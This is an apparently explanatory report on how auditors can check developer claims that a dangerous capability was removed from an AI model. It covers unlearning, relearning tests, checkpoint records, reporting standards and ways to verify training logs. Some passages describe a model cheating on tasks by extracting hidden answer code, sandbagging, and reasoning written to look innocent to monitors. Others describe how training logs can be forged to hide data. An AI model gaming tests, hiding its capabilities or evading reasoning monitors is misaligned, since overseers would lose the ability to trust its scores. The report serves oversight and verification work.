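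Results for RMU fall both above and below 1. Shilov and colleagues and Rathi and Radford used it instead of filtering, whereas Glarou and Jaggi applied it to models that had already trained on filtered data. A developer who reported only that RMU "resists relearning better than filtering" could be accurate if RMU was applied after filtering, but badly wrong if it was used instead of filtering. The result also depends on the comparison chosen, as Rathi and Radford's two figures for the same RMU model show.

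The last row is harder to interpret. A model that had never read about medicine would have r = 1, so none of the three states predicts a value of 20. Training had done more to this model than leave it ignorant. Its scores before fine-tuning also suggest this. At 1,030 million parameters, filtering alone raised the loss on medical papers by 0.21, while filtering with suppression raised it by 8.04. If the loss is in natural logarithms, as is usual, the suppressed model gave a typical word or word-piece in those papers about 2,500 times less probability than the filtered model did. A gap that large comes from training against the text rather than from never having seen it.

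A suppressed model could resist relearning for at least two reasons. It might retain even less relevant knowledge than the filtered model, because suppression also removed what it had learned from related subjects. Or its weights might be in a state from which fine-tuning makes slow progress, regardless of what knowledge they still contain. The capability could then still be present, and an evaluator who stopped a relearning test early would wrongly conclude that it was gone. Glarou and Jaggi leave the explanation to future work.

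Deeb and Roger warn that relearning time is a poor measure for methods designed to slow fine-tuning. They examined one such method, RepNoise, which adds noise to a model's internal signals on harmful text. After searching more widely for good fine-tuning settings, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model.

The two explanations differ mostly in the model's history. Glarou and Jaggi's filter removed 99 percent of the medical documents in a test sample, so their main models had little medical knowledge to hide. They also applied suppression to a 113-million-parameter model trained on unfiltered data, including medical text, and this too made recovery harder. They suggest that a larger model might be able to keep the knowledge while learning not to show it. An auditor who knew only how hard recovery was could not tell these cases apart, but one who also had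 the filter record and the description of the method could.

### What the documentation must contain

A developer may leave the method out altogether, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.7. If it does describe the method, an auditor needs the following to judge what a low score means:

- **The method and its purpose.** This means the loss function and preferably the code. Deeb and Roger also ask researchers to state whether they meant to remove the information or only to make it harder to reach.
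- **The starting weights.** The record should say whether the model had already learned the subject and, in the case of distillation, whether the new model began from random weights, damaged weights or a copy.
- **The forget set.** Its sources, size and format all matter, and so does any cut the developer made. For its RMU baseline, *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) sampled 2,000 pieces of text and trimmed or padded each to 512 tokens, so a method can miss most of a long paper that is nominally in the set.
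- **The retain set.** The same paper used Wikipedia text and says that its content is "presumed unrelated" to the forget set. If the presumption is wrong, the method protects some of what it is supposed to remove.
- **Layers and strength.** The list should cover which weights changed, the weights given to the forget and retain terms, the learning rate, the number of steps and the scale of the activations.
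- **Timing.** The developer should give the points at which the method started and stopped, and how often it ran in between.
- **Later training.** The record should list everything that changed the weights afterwards and give new test results for the released version.
- **How the developer chose the settings.** The record should give the number of versions it tried, the tests it used to choose between them, and whether it later reported the same tests as results.

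### When the test was part of the tuning

The last item on the list is easy to overlook because tuning on the benchmark is normal practice in research. *Beyond Forgetting* openly describes fixing the forget weights for the methods it compares, trying combinations of retain weights and selecting the best by their MMLU and WMDP scores. This is a reasonable way to give each method its best chance in a comparison, but a poor way to find out whether a capability is gone.

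Suppose a developer's unlearning method barely changes what a model knows about biology, but each run has a 1 in 10 chance of disrupting how the model handles four-option questions and lowering its WMDP score to about 26 percent. A method that really removes the knowledge would produce that score 9 times in 10. If the developer does one run and gets 26 percent, the result is nine times as likely with the effective method as with the ineffective one, so it is good evidence that the method affected the model's knowledge.

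Now suppose the developer tries 40 settings and keeps the one with the lowest score. Even with the useless method, the chance that at least one run scores that low is

1 − 0.9⁴⁰ ≈ 0.985,

if the runs are independent. The effective method would almost certainly produce one too. The developer reports the same 26 percent as before, but it is now about equally likely in both cases and so tells an auditor almost nothing. Runs with similar settings are not really independent, which would lower the figure somewhat, but a developer can also try far more than 40.

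Some evidence supports the assumption that a method can change a model's answers to the questions more than its underlying knowledge. Deeb and Roger found that gradient difference performed best when the unlearning data and the test were both in multiple-choice form. In Łucki and colleagues' comparison, the NPO and DPO models had trained on questions that GPT-4 wrote from the WMDP documents, so they scored low on material similar to their training data.

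The remedy is to keep some questions out of the tuning and use them once, at the end. Setting aside a random half of WMDP guards against luck but not against an effect limited to its question format, so the reserved questions should include some in another format, preferably written by someone else. A relearning test can serve the same purpose if the developer did not use its result to choose the settings. Glarou and Jaggi did use it that way for RMU, picking the version that resisted relearning longest among those with acceptable general performance. This made their comparison stricter, because RMU was the method they were comparing with their own. A developer that chose its release model this way would need to test it with an attack it had not tuned against before the result could count as evidence.

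## Training logs, checkpoints and internal evaluation results

A filter record and a description of the unlearning method document what a developer did to a model. To find out when the model gained or lost the capability, an auditor needs evidence from the training run and from the tests the developer ran during it.

### What a training log contains

Training software writes a log that usually records, at each step, the loss on the current batch of text, the learning rate (which controls how far a step can change the weights) and the size of the change. The configuration files stored with the log list the datasets, their proportions and the random seed that fixed the order of the documents. With the seed and the same version of the data, an auditor can work out which documents the model had been trained on by any given step. The log also records when training crashed or restarted and when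 the software saved a checkpoint.

The overall loss is almost useless for judging whether a removal worked. Suppose 0.1 percent of the training text is about the removed subject and unlearning raises the loss on that text by 2, which is a very large change. The overall loss rises by only 0.002, too little to notice among the ordinary differences between batches. The developer has to measure the loss separately on a fixed set of texts about the subject, which it can still do after training if it kept the checkpoints.

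A log of the data order is more useful, because if a model's score on the subject jumps between two checkpoints, the auditor can look up which data the model was trained on in between. The log also shows whether the software ever loaded a dataset that the developer reports excluding.

When the loss suddenly jumps, engineers may restart training from an earlier checkpoint, sometimes skipping the batches that came just before the jump. The log then contains abandoned branches, whose scores are weak evidence about the released model, and the new branch may use a different version of the data. An auditor therefore needs a record of which checkpoint each later one was trained from, starting with the first random weights and ending with the released model.

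### Reading a series of checkpoints

Suppose a developer claims to have used unlearning to remove a model's knowledge of a subject, and gives an auditor eight checkpoints. The auditor tests each checkpoint on 2,000 four-option questions, 1,000 about the removed subject and 1,000 about a neighbouring subject that the developer meant to keep. The figures in this example are invented.

| Checkpoint | Point in training | Removed subject | Neighbouring subject |
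|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% of pretraining | 25% | 27% |
| 2 | 40% of pretraining | 33% | 38% |
| 3 | 70% of pretraining | 41% | 46% |
| 4 | End of pretraining | 45% | 51% |
| 5 | End of midtraining | 58% | 60% |
| 6 | After instruction training | 59% | 62% |
| 7 | After unlearning | 27% | 60% |
| 8 | Release | 30% | 61% |

The standard error of a score *p* on *n* questions is

√(p(1 − p) ÷ n),

which is about 1.4 percentage points for a model that guesses here. Such a model would nearly always score between 22 and 28 percent. Checkpoint 2 is well above that range, so the model had started to learn the subject by then. Midtraining added 13 points, more than the last 60 percent of pretraining did. The neighbouring subject gained 9 points in midtraining, so part of the rise may be general improvement, but the auditor should search the midtraining data for the removed subject.

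The fall from 59 to 27 percent places the intervention between checkpoints 6 and 7. The score on the neighbouring subject fell by only 2 points, which suggests the model could still handle the question format. If both scores had fallen sharply, the method might simply have damaged the model. A slow decline over several checkpoints would have suggested ordinary forgetting, which can happen when later training data contain nothing on a subject.

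The released model's score of 30 percent is above the range expected from guessing. The rise from 27 percent is small enough to be chance, but later training on harmless data can also partly undo unlearning. The auditor should therefore compare the two checkpoints' answers question by question.

These scores cannot show whether the capability was erased or hidden. To find out, the auditor fine-tunes the released model on the removed subject until it scores 50 percent, then divides the number of tokens this took by the number needed by a similar model that never saw the subject. For example, if the similar model needs 60 million tokens and the released model needs 4 million, the ratio *r* is about 0.07 and the capability was hidden. If the released model needs 55 million, *r* is about 0.92, and "erased" is a fair description.

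If the removed subject had stayed between 22 and 28 percent at every checkpoint while the neighbouring subject improved, the likeliest explanation would be that the model never learned it. The neighbouring subject matters here because it shows that the checkpoints were able to answer questions of this kind. Even so, a flat series can mislead in several ways:

- The model may have learned and unlearned the subject between two saved checkpoints. The order of the data would show this.
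- The developer may have suppressed the subject throughout pretraining, as Glarou and Jaggi did with medicine. Accuracy might then never rise, but the loss on the subject could be far higher than ignorance alone would cause.
- The developer may have stored the subject in parameters that it can switch off, as Shilov and colleagues did with biology. The auditor then has to test each checkpoint with those parameters switched on.

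### The missing comparison model

The hardest number to obtain in the example is the 60 million tokens needed to teach the subject to a model that never saw it. Without that number, nobody can tell whether relearning was slow enough for the capability to count as erased.

The developer's log would give too high a baseline for how many tokens a model needs to learn a subject it doesn't know. An auditor could use the order of the data to count how many tokens on the subject the model had read before it first scored 50 percent. But the model was still learning language and general science during pretraining, and it met the subject in scattered documents. A finished model usually learns much faster when fine-tuned on concentrated material, even if the subject is new to it. An auditor who used the count from the log as the baseline could therefore mistake an erased capability for a hidden one.

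The right baseline is a model with the same design and training, except that its data left out the subject. For biology, the models O'Brien and colleagues released are the closest to a ready-made set. For narrower subjects, researchers can use the Pythia models from the research group EleutherAI or the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, which come with their training data and many checkpoints. They can search the data for a topic that never appears, or choose a checkpoint from before a topic first appears. These models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, though, and larger models may learn a new subject at a different speed.

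A filtered model is also an imperfect baseline if its filter missed many documents. It will have learned a little about the subject from them and will learn the rest quickly, which raises *r* and makes the unlearning method look better than it is.

Developers of large models rarely have a matching model that was never trained on the subject. They can use several substitutes, each with its own bias.

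| Substitute | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier checkpoint of the same model | Learning speed before the model met the subject | Works only if the subject came late, for instance in midtraining; a much earlier checkpoint learns everything more slowly |
| A pair of small models, one of them filtered | The ratio *r* at small scale | The ratio can change with size, as it did from about 3 to 20 in Glarou and Jaggi's experiments |
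| The model before unlearning, after the same fine-tuning | How close the unlearned model comes to full recovery | Gives no first-learning cost |
| A control subject that is new to the released model | The model's own speed with unfamiliar material | The control may be easier or harder than the removed subject |

The control subject could be invented, or it could be research published after the model's training data ends. To correct for a difference in difficulty, the developer can teach both subjects to a small model that knows neither. Let *T* be the number of tokens needed to reach a set score:

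estimated baseline = T(control, released model) × T(removed, small model) ÷ T(control, small model).

If the released model learns the control subject in 25 million tokens, and the small model needs 12 million for the removed subject and 5 million for the control, the estimate is 25 × 12 ÷ 5 = 60 million tokens. This assumes that the ratio of difficulty between the two subjects is the same for both models, which the developer would have to check on subjects it did not remove. The estimate is rough, but it could distinguish an *r* of 0.07 from one of 0.92.

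### What Anthropic holds on Claude Opus 5

The Opus 5 system card shows what kinds of internal results a large developer keeps, though Anthropic did not claim to have removed a capability from the model. Anthropic generally tests several checkpoints, which it calls snapshots, during training. It bases its final judgement on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. It also tests a helpful-only version for some risks.

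The published results give much less detail. For biology, Anthropic reports the highest score from any checkpoint on each test, without identifying the checkpoint in the written results. This is a sensible way to estimate the upper limit of a model's capability, although chance raises the figure a little. In the invented example, the best of eight checkpoints that all answered at random would score about 27 percent on average. If a developer claimed to have removed a capability, however, the highest score would probably come from before the removal, so readers could not see the fall.

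Anthropic ran its tests of AI research ability on an earlier snapshot that it considered representative of the final model. Testing an earlier snapshot would not be enough after unlearning, because two snapshots a few hours apart could have very different capabilities. The company also keeps internal measures of how much AI speeds up its own research, but says it publishes only limited information about them "for competitive reasons".

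Evaluation results can differ greatly between a helpful-only model and the fully trained one. In a simulated influence campaign on social media, the helpful-only version of Opus 5 had median scores of 23.5 and 26.0 out of 32 on two scenarios, while the fully trained model refused both. A report that gave only the refusals would not have shown what the model could do.

The meaning of a helpful-only version's score on a removed capability depends on which checkpoint the version was made from. A version made from a checkpoint saved before unlearning will score high even if the unlearning worked perfectly. If the developer made it after unlearning, a high score shows that the capability survived. Anthropic describes its helpful-only version as having no safeguards, but a developer that counted unlearning as a safeguard could use the same words for a model that had never undergone it. A record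 of which checkpoint each version was made from would show whether the helpful-only version had undergone unlearning.

### How hard the evaluators tried

A low score after removal is stronger evidence that the capability is gone if the developer tried as hard to get a high score as it did before removal. The records should therefore describe the effort put into both tests, including the number of attempts, the tools, the computing budget and any fine-tuning.

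Evaluators can show that more effort would not help by measuring how the score changes with the budget. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems, did this in 2025 with OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It allowed the model up to 32 million tokens per attempt at a software task and found only modest gains beyond 5 million. It also ran the model with OpenAI's own Codex software, which seemed to do worse than METR's. OpenAI assured METR that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. An outsider has no good way to discover such a technique alone, so a developer's internal notes on what worked are valuable evidence.

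Small increases in effort can also raise scores less than expected. When Anthropic's test software prompted Opus 5 to continue after it stopped early, the model's average on ExploitBench rose only from 9.62 to 10.14 out of 16 flags.

Anthropic ran only automated tests of Opus 5 for biological and chemical risks. It skipped expert red-teaming and trials of whether the model helps people because it judged that the model did not exceed Mythos 5. That is a reasonable way to save effort when a stronger model is already in use. A developer that claims to have removed a capability could not rely on the same argument, because it is claiming that the model is weaker in that area than its general ability suggests. Anthropic calls getting the most scientific help out of a model "challenging and error-prone", even for experienced researchers.

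A model can also fail a long task for reasons unrelated to its knowledge of the subject, and an auditor who saw only the failure might take it as evidence of a successful removal. In a small experiment, for example, Anthropic asked models to plan and run a 24-hour campaign to design 30 proteins. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early snapshot of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs in one run and none in the other. Anthropic says Opus 5 got stuck checking its own work, and the finished Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on the automated biology tests. Three runs are too few to measure the gap between the models.

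### What published reports include

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for how developers report tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups, and some apply only to certain kinds of test. Several are directly relevant to claims that a capability was removed. Developers should identify the exact version of the model, state which safeguards were active, describe the elicitation, give results under other test conditions, and say what finding would prove their conclusion wrong.

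STREAM recommends that developers state which scores would indicate that a capability is present or absent, and whether they chose those scores before the test. In one of its example answers, the developer registers in advance that a score below 60 percent would be strong evidence against expert-level laboratory troubleshooting, because science undergraduates score 60 percent. A developer that picks the threshold after seeing the score could make almost any result look reassuring.

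If a detail is too hazardous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend showing it to an independent body and printing that body's statement in the report. They stress that STREAM covers the quality of the reporting, not of the test. The checklist has no item for scores from before a removal, from other checkpoints or from a comparison model never trained on the subject. A developer could report these scores under the criterion for results under other test conditions, but it could probably satisfy that criterion without them.

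In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) scored three reports from spring 2025 against the STREAM standard. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and all predated STREAM. Of the 23 criteria counted, 8 were fully met by at least one report and another 8 were partly met by at least one. No report met the other 7, which include full details of elicitation and the conditions that would prove a conclusion wrong. Those two are among the items an auditor most needs to interpret a low score.

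Results varied a lot from test to test, even within one report. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one o3 test and 8 of 22 for another. Google DeepMind met no more than 5 of 19 for any test. Reed and colleagues chose companies that were among the most open, so reports by other developers at the time probably met fewer criteria.

In one case, the test format hid a real difference between two models. OpenAI gave o3 and its predecessor o1 a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer, and both scored 59 percent. SecureBio, which designed the test, later required the models to pick every correct answer. o1 then scored 35 percent and o3 scored 44 percent. A comparison of a model before and after unlearning could miss a real difference in the same way, particularly if shortcuts in the answer choices keep both scores high.

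Even a detailed report covers only the tests the developer chose to include. Brundage and colleagues note that outsiders can rarely tell from public information whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. McCaslin and colleagues cite a related practice of reporting results only for models with safeguards in place.

The testing software could automatically record the date, checkpoint, prompt, budget and score of every test run, including abandoned runs. An auditor could then compare this register with the published report and check whether the developer had tuned the unlearning method on the benchmark used to evaluate it.

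A developer may have good reasons to change what it reports. For an RNA sequence design test, Anthropic decided that two new measures separated recent models better than the measures in its earlier system cards. It published both sets and kept applying its thresholds to the old measures, so readers can see that the change did not move the thresholds.

### Checking for deliberate underperformance

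A model might also score low because it is sandbagging. Evaluators commonly check for this by reading the model's reasoning during tests. Anthropic reports that its automated monitoring of Opus 5 found no sandbagging. During training, Anthropic did notice cases in which the model chose a different answer from the one it had settled on in its reasoning. Anthropic does not describe these as sandbagging, but an auditor would want to know whether any of them came from tests of dangerous capabilities.

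Reading a model's reasoning works best for detecting deliberate failure. It is a poor check for a suppressed capability, because an unlearned model can give a wrong answer without thinking about hiding the right one. The check is also less reliable if training penalised reasoning that looked bad, since the model may have learned to write innocent-looking reasoning. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found it reassuring that OpenAI had avoided such training. It said it would worry more if future models showed much less bad behaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

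Another check compares the score with what the developer would expect. Larger training runs usually improve scores across many subjects at once, so if a model scores well on general biology but far below the expected level on one branch of it, something specific to that branch must explain the gap. The filter record or the unlearning documentation may show what it was. If neither does, concealment becomes more plausible.

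### What outside reviewers learned from unpublished results

METR has asked developers for information of this kind. Its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max included a summary of OpenAI's assurances, one of which was "Relevant capabilities were not artificially suppressed in the model." METR needed this assurance because suppressed capabilities would have made its estimate of the model's ability too low. It did not verify the statement and assumed that it was true. METR wrote in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that OpenAI's answers to a similar checklist for GPT-5 made it more confident that its measurements were not misleading. One sentence from the developer is still very weak evidence. Results on the relevant tests from a series of checkpoints would have supported the same claim with evidence that METR could examine.

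Unpublished results mattered more in the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures the length of the software tasks that a model completes half the time, where length is how long a human would take. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure robust, but still concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. These internal scores helped make up for the unreliable estimate, but they also made METR's conclusion depend partly on OpenAI's own figures.

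In another case, unpublished material exposed a mistake. Anthropic had argued in a published report that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research and development. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. The company wrote that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

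METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes what METR learned when Anthropic shared the survey questions and answered follow-up questions. Anthropic had already disclosed that five employees at first gave answers implying a higher risk. Anthropic contacted them to clarify, but one never directly said that the model fell short of the threshold. METR therefore judged the published sentence inaccurate and expected Anthropic to correct it. Another weakness was that the lowest probability an employee could choose was "<50%", so someone who thought the chance was 40 percent would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was almost zero.

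METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but it found the report's evidence inadequate. METR relied instead on its own tests of the model and on the absence of credible reports of such automation during months of public use. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, and OpenAI had to approve METR's posts about its models. METR says that Anthropic made no redactions and that OpenAI's review of the GPT-5.6 Sol post did not change its conclusions.

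The survey concerned the automation of research, but its main flaws could easily appear in tests of a removed capability. A summary such as "no test found the capability" can omit that a test was unfinished or that its threshold was too coarse to mean much. Anthropic also followed up only with employees whose answers implied a higher risk, and METR warned that this could bias the result downwards. A developer that repeats only the tests in which a removed capability reappeared would introduce the same bias.

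## Whether the records can be checked

METR could correct Anthropic's published sentence because Anthropic gave METR the survey answers. Training records are harder to correct this way because the developer keeps them on its own computers and can edit them. The obvious way to check a training log is to repeat part of the training and see whether it produces the same weights. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) showed that a false log can pass this check.

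### Two datasets, one model

Training software changes the weights in steps. At each step it takes a batch of *b* examples and works out a gradient for each one, which is the direction in which changing the weights would raise the loss fastest. It then moves the weights in the opposite direction to the average gradient:

w_next = w − η · (1 ÷ b) · Σ ∇L(w, xᵢ),

where *w* stands for the weights, η for the learning rate and ∇L(w, xᵢ) for the gradient on example *xᵢ*. The examples affect the new weights only through their average gradient, so any other batch with the same average would have had the same effect.

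Suppose a model has a single weight, which starts at 0, and its loss on a number *x* is ½(w − x)². The gradient is then w − x. With a learning rate of 0.5 and a batch of 2 and 8, the average gradient is −5 and the weight moves to 2.5. A batch of 4 and 6 also moves it to 2.5. A developer that had promised not to train on the number 8 could therefore train on 2 and 8 and write "4 and 6" in the log. Anyone who repeated the step from the log would get the same weight and would not detect the false entry.

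A real model has millions or billions of weights, so an exact match is much harder to find. But a verifier usually has to accept small differences, because the same calculation can come out slightly differently on different chips. Thudi and colleagues prove that large batches make near matches likely. Let σ² be the total variance of the gradients of single examples. The chance that a batch's average gradient lies ε or more from the overall mean is at most

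σ² ÷ (b · ε²).

If σ² is 1 and ε is 0.1, this limit is 10 percent for a batch of 1,000 and 1 percent for a batch of 10,000. Two large batches from the same source will therefore probably change the weights in nearly the same way, even if they share no examples.

The researchers tried this on LeNet-5, a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They replaced batches that contained a chosen image with batches that did not. With 1,000 images per batch, the recomputed weights differed from the logged ones by only about 10⁻⁶.

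Neither the final weights nor a series of checkpoints can therefore prove that a developer left out particular data. The problem is worse for claims of unlearning than for disputes over who owns a model, because the developer already has the real training history and needs to falsify only the steps that used the forbidden data. A thief who claims a stolen model as their own has only the final weights and must invent the whole history.

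Thudi and colleagues conclude that the only auditable claim a developer can make about unlearning is that it ran a particular algorithm and that outsiders could scrutinise the run. For a filtered model, the equivalent claim would be that the developer ran a named filter on a named dataset and trained on the remaining data.

### From one example to a whole subject

The proof assumes that the original data and the replacements come from the same distribution. This is reasonable when a developer deletes one person's photograph, but deleting a whole subject changes the distribution. If documents on the subject make up a share *s* of each batch, replacing them with other documents shifts the expected average gradient by

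s · ‖μ_subject − μ_other‖,

where each μ is the mean gradient for one kind of document. Larger batches do not shrink this gap. In the toy example, suppose the permitted numbers run from 0 to 10 and the forbidden number is 100. A batch of 8 and 100 has an average of 54, which no pair of permitted numbers can match.

The gap can still be small if the subject is rare. If 0.1 percent of documents are on the subject and a batch holds 1,000 documents, a batch contains about one of them on average. Each replacement might be fairly easy, but the developer would have to alter about 63 percent of training steps. Forging should be harder in midtraining, where a batch may contain many documents on the subject.

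Later experiments support this. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, trained four networks with between 1,601 and 5.7 million parameters. They measured how much honest recomputations differ, then applied the published forging methods. When they replaced every example in a batch, the errors in two common number formats were at least 10,000 times larger than the largest honest error, and in a third, bfloat16, about 100 times larger.

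Replacing a single example gave mixed results. With bfloat16, which developers often use to train large language models, and batches of 100, the forging errors were sometimes no larger than honest ones. The errors tended to be larger when the model's loss on the replaced example was high, so the documents that a model still has most to learn from may be the hardest to replace.

Suliman and colleagues conclude that a well-informed verifier would detect the existing attacks, but they warn that deciding how much error to allow is difficult. Repeating a step on the original hardware and software can give an identical result if certain speed optimisations are off. On a different chip, an honest developer's error could be 100 times larger than the verifier expects, so the developer would fail the test.

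*Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023), by Baluta and colleagues, gives conditions under which no other batch could have produced a given training step. A verifier can check these conditions on real checkpoints, and they held at every checkpoint the researchers sampled. Suliman and colleagues point out that this analysis allows no recomputation error, which is unrealistic when the verifier lacks the original hardware.

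Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, allow some error and show mathematically that suitable replacements are rare. For data with *d* dimensions, the volume of examples whose gradient matches a target to within ε shrinks roughly in proportion to

ε^((d − r) ÷ 2),

where *r* is a smaller number that depends on the model. If d − r were 10, a tolerance ten times stricter would shrink the volume by a factor of 100,000. A forger could search for such examples on purpose, but Dixit and colleagues expect them to look unlike natural data, so statistical tests could find them. Their proof treats data as continuous, while text is made of separate tokens, so the result may not carry over exactly. They also observe that removing a whole class or cluster of data is likely to change the retrained model a great deal, which gives a developer more reason to cheat.

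For isolated facts, the information inequality used earlier for omitted data shows where a forger must hide information missing from the logged documents. If the released weights contain the answer to an arbitrary question and the logged documents do not, the answer must have come in through the starting weights, the choice and order of the batches, or the small errors that the verifier tolerates. A forger chooses the replacement batches after training, when the real weights are known. Fixing the starting weights and the data order before training would remove most of this freedom.

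A dishonest developer would probably find it easier to leave a dataset or a whole training stage out of the log than to alter thousands of steps. To catch such an omission, a verifier needs the full chain of checkpoints and evidence that training on the logged data produced each checkpoint from the previous one.

### Ways to make a record checkable

The table lists five kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest.

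| Evidence | What the developer supplies | What the verifier does | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed statement | A description of the data and method | Confirms who signed it | Whether it is true |
| Hash commitment | Fingerprints of the data and code, made before training | Recomputes the fingerprints from the files | Whether the developer trained on those files and no others |
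| Re-run training segments | Data, code, settings and checkpoints | Repeats a sample of the training | Small additions outside the sample |
| Secure hardware | A training run inside a protected part of a chip | Checks a report that the chip has signed | Whether the chip is sound, and whether more training took place elsewhere |
| Cryptographic proof | A mathematical proof that the training followed the stated program | Checks the proof | Where the data came from |

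None of these methods can show whether a document is about the forbidden subject, so someone still has to read a sample of the data, as with any filter record.

A signed statement costs almost nothing and works for a model of any size. OpenAI's assurance to METR that it had not suppressed relevant capabilities was a statement of this general kind. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) observed that developers could in theory provide verifiable evidence about their training data but tended to make general claims that nobody could check, especially about fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A signature does identify who is responsible if the statement is false, which matters most where the law penalises false statements.

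### Committing to the data before training

A *hash* is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, and in practice nobody can construct another file with the same hash. Before training, the developer can publish hashes of its dataset, filter code and settings, or deposit the hashes with a third party. If the developer later shows an auditor a different dataset, the hashes will not match.

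This takes little computing and storage even for the largest models, because the amount needed depends on the size of the data and code. With a common 32-byte hash, the fingerprints for the 410 million documents in O'Brien and colleagues' pretraining data would take up about 13 gigabytes. The developer can build a *Merkle tree* by combining these hashes in pairs, then doing the same with the results until a single hash represents the whole dataset. To prove that one document belongs to the dataset, the developer would have to reveal only that document and about 29 hashes.

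Proving that a document is absent from the training data is much harder than proving that one is present. An auditor could search the developer's list of document hashes for the hash of a known dangerous paper, but would miss the paper if the developer's copy had even one extra comma, because its hash would be different. The auditor therefore needs access to the documents themselves, even if only under supervision.

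Commitments make it harder for a developer to change its account of a project later. A developer that had committed to a filter threshold could not quietly report a stricter one after disappointing test results. If it committed to its unlearning settings before running the final tests, an auditor could more easily tell whether it had used those tests for tuning. However, the developer could still commit to a clean dataset and train on another one.

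### Re-running parts of the training

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to connect the data to the weights. During training, the developer saves checkpoints, a list of the examples used between them, signatures of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate. A verifier loads a checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next one, and measures how far the result is from the developer's checkpoint. Jia and colleagues designed the scheme to settle who had trained a model. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposed using it to check that a developer had trained on no other dataset, but warned that companies might not want to reveal their training records.

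Repeating every segment would take as much compute as the original training, so the verifier checks a sample. If 10 percent of the segments are false, 29 random checks have about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. If only one segment in 1,000 is false, the chance falls to about 3 percent. A verifier should therefore choose segments from short but influential stages, such as midtraining and fine-tuning, rather than rely on a random sample to include them.

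*SciCheck* (2026) reduces the storage this requires. At the end of each pass through the data, the developer puts the hashes of that pass's checkpoints into a Merkle tree and records the top hash on a public ledger. A random number generated after this commitment then determines which segments will be checked, and the developer can delete the checkpoints for the rest. Language models often go through most of their data only once, so a developer would have to commit more than once per pass to save much space.

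Researchers have found ways to defeat the original proof-of-learning scheme. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) sets a stricter goal, called proof of training data, in which the verifier should be able to confirm which data produced the weights even if the developer is willing to use a great deal of computing to produce a false record. The paper combines segment checks with two other defences.

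One is to calculate the random seed from the data:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ s_rand),

where *H* is the hash function, the *d*s are the training examples, ∘ means joining the hashes end to end, and *s_rand* is a number the developer chooses so that it can run more than one experiment. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. Replacing even one document would change the whole order, which would no longer fit the checkpoints. This removes most of the freedom that forging requires.

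The other defence uses the fact that a model is unusually good at predicting text it has just trained on. For a document *d* and weights *W*, Choi and colleagues calculate

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen documents − loss on d.

This value normally peaks at the checkpoint straight after the model trained on the document, so a verifier can test whether the model trained on the listed documents at the listed time. Checking 1 percent of the data this way takes about 1.3 percent of the original training compute, and repeating any segments takes more compute. The researchers ran their main experiments on a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and also found the effect in Pythia models with up to 1 billion parameters.

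When a developer claims to have removed a capability, the worry is that it trained the model on documents it did not list. The memorisation test is poorly suited to this because it can only catch a developer that lists documents it did not use. Choi and colleagues simulated the problem by adding unreported data to one of GPT-2's 18 training segments. The memorisation test did not detect the addition, but the weights had changed by a suspicious amount in that segment, and repeating the segment exposed the difference.

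Choi and colleagues' smaller addition was text from GitHub equal to 5 percent of the segment, about 25 million tokens. Glarou and Jaggi's largest suppressed model needed only about 2 million tokens to catch up with an unfiltered model on medical text. Choi and colleagues concede that their method would miss a modest amount of data added to a few segments, and that much could be enough to restore a capability. An auditor who knows the forbidden subject could improve the odds of detecting it by running the memorisation test on their own collection of documents about the subject, but only if the developer had used some of the same documents.

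The protocol's seed-based defence also does not work for reinforcement learning, because the developer does not know the data in advance. The verifier needs suitable hardware and access to confidential data, code and weights. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust. They call their methods an opening proposal and warn that a combination of attacks might defeat them.

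Re-running works better for unlearning, which is usually short enough to repeat in full. Given the weights from before unlearning, the forget and retain sets, the code and the settings, a verifier could confirm that the developer used RMU with a strength of 10, for example, and that the result matches the released model. Thudi and colleagues consider this kind of claim about an algorithm auditable. The check would not show whether RMU had erased the capability or hidden it.

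### Secure hardware and cryptographic proofs

Some processors have an *enclave*, a protected area of memory that the rest of the computer cannot read or change. The processor can sign a report that identifies the code running there, and an outsider can check the signature. *Proof of Unlearning* (Weng, Yao and colleagues, 2022) presents a system that uses Intel's SGX enclaves in this way. The operator has to prove that the original model learned the data to be removed, and then that the new model came from a correct unlearning process.

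The system also checks that later answers come from the new model. Without this check, the operator could unlearn the data from one copy and keep serving another. Similarly, a developer could show an auditor filtered weights and release different ones. If the released weights are public, the auditor can detect this by comparing hashes. For a closed model, the auditor needs evidence from the computers that serve it.

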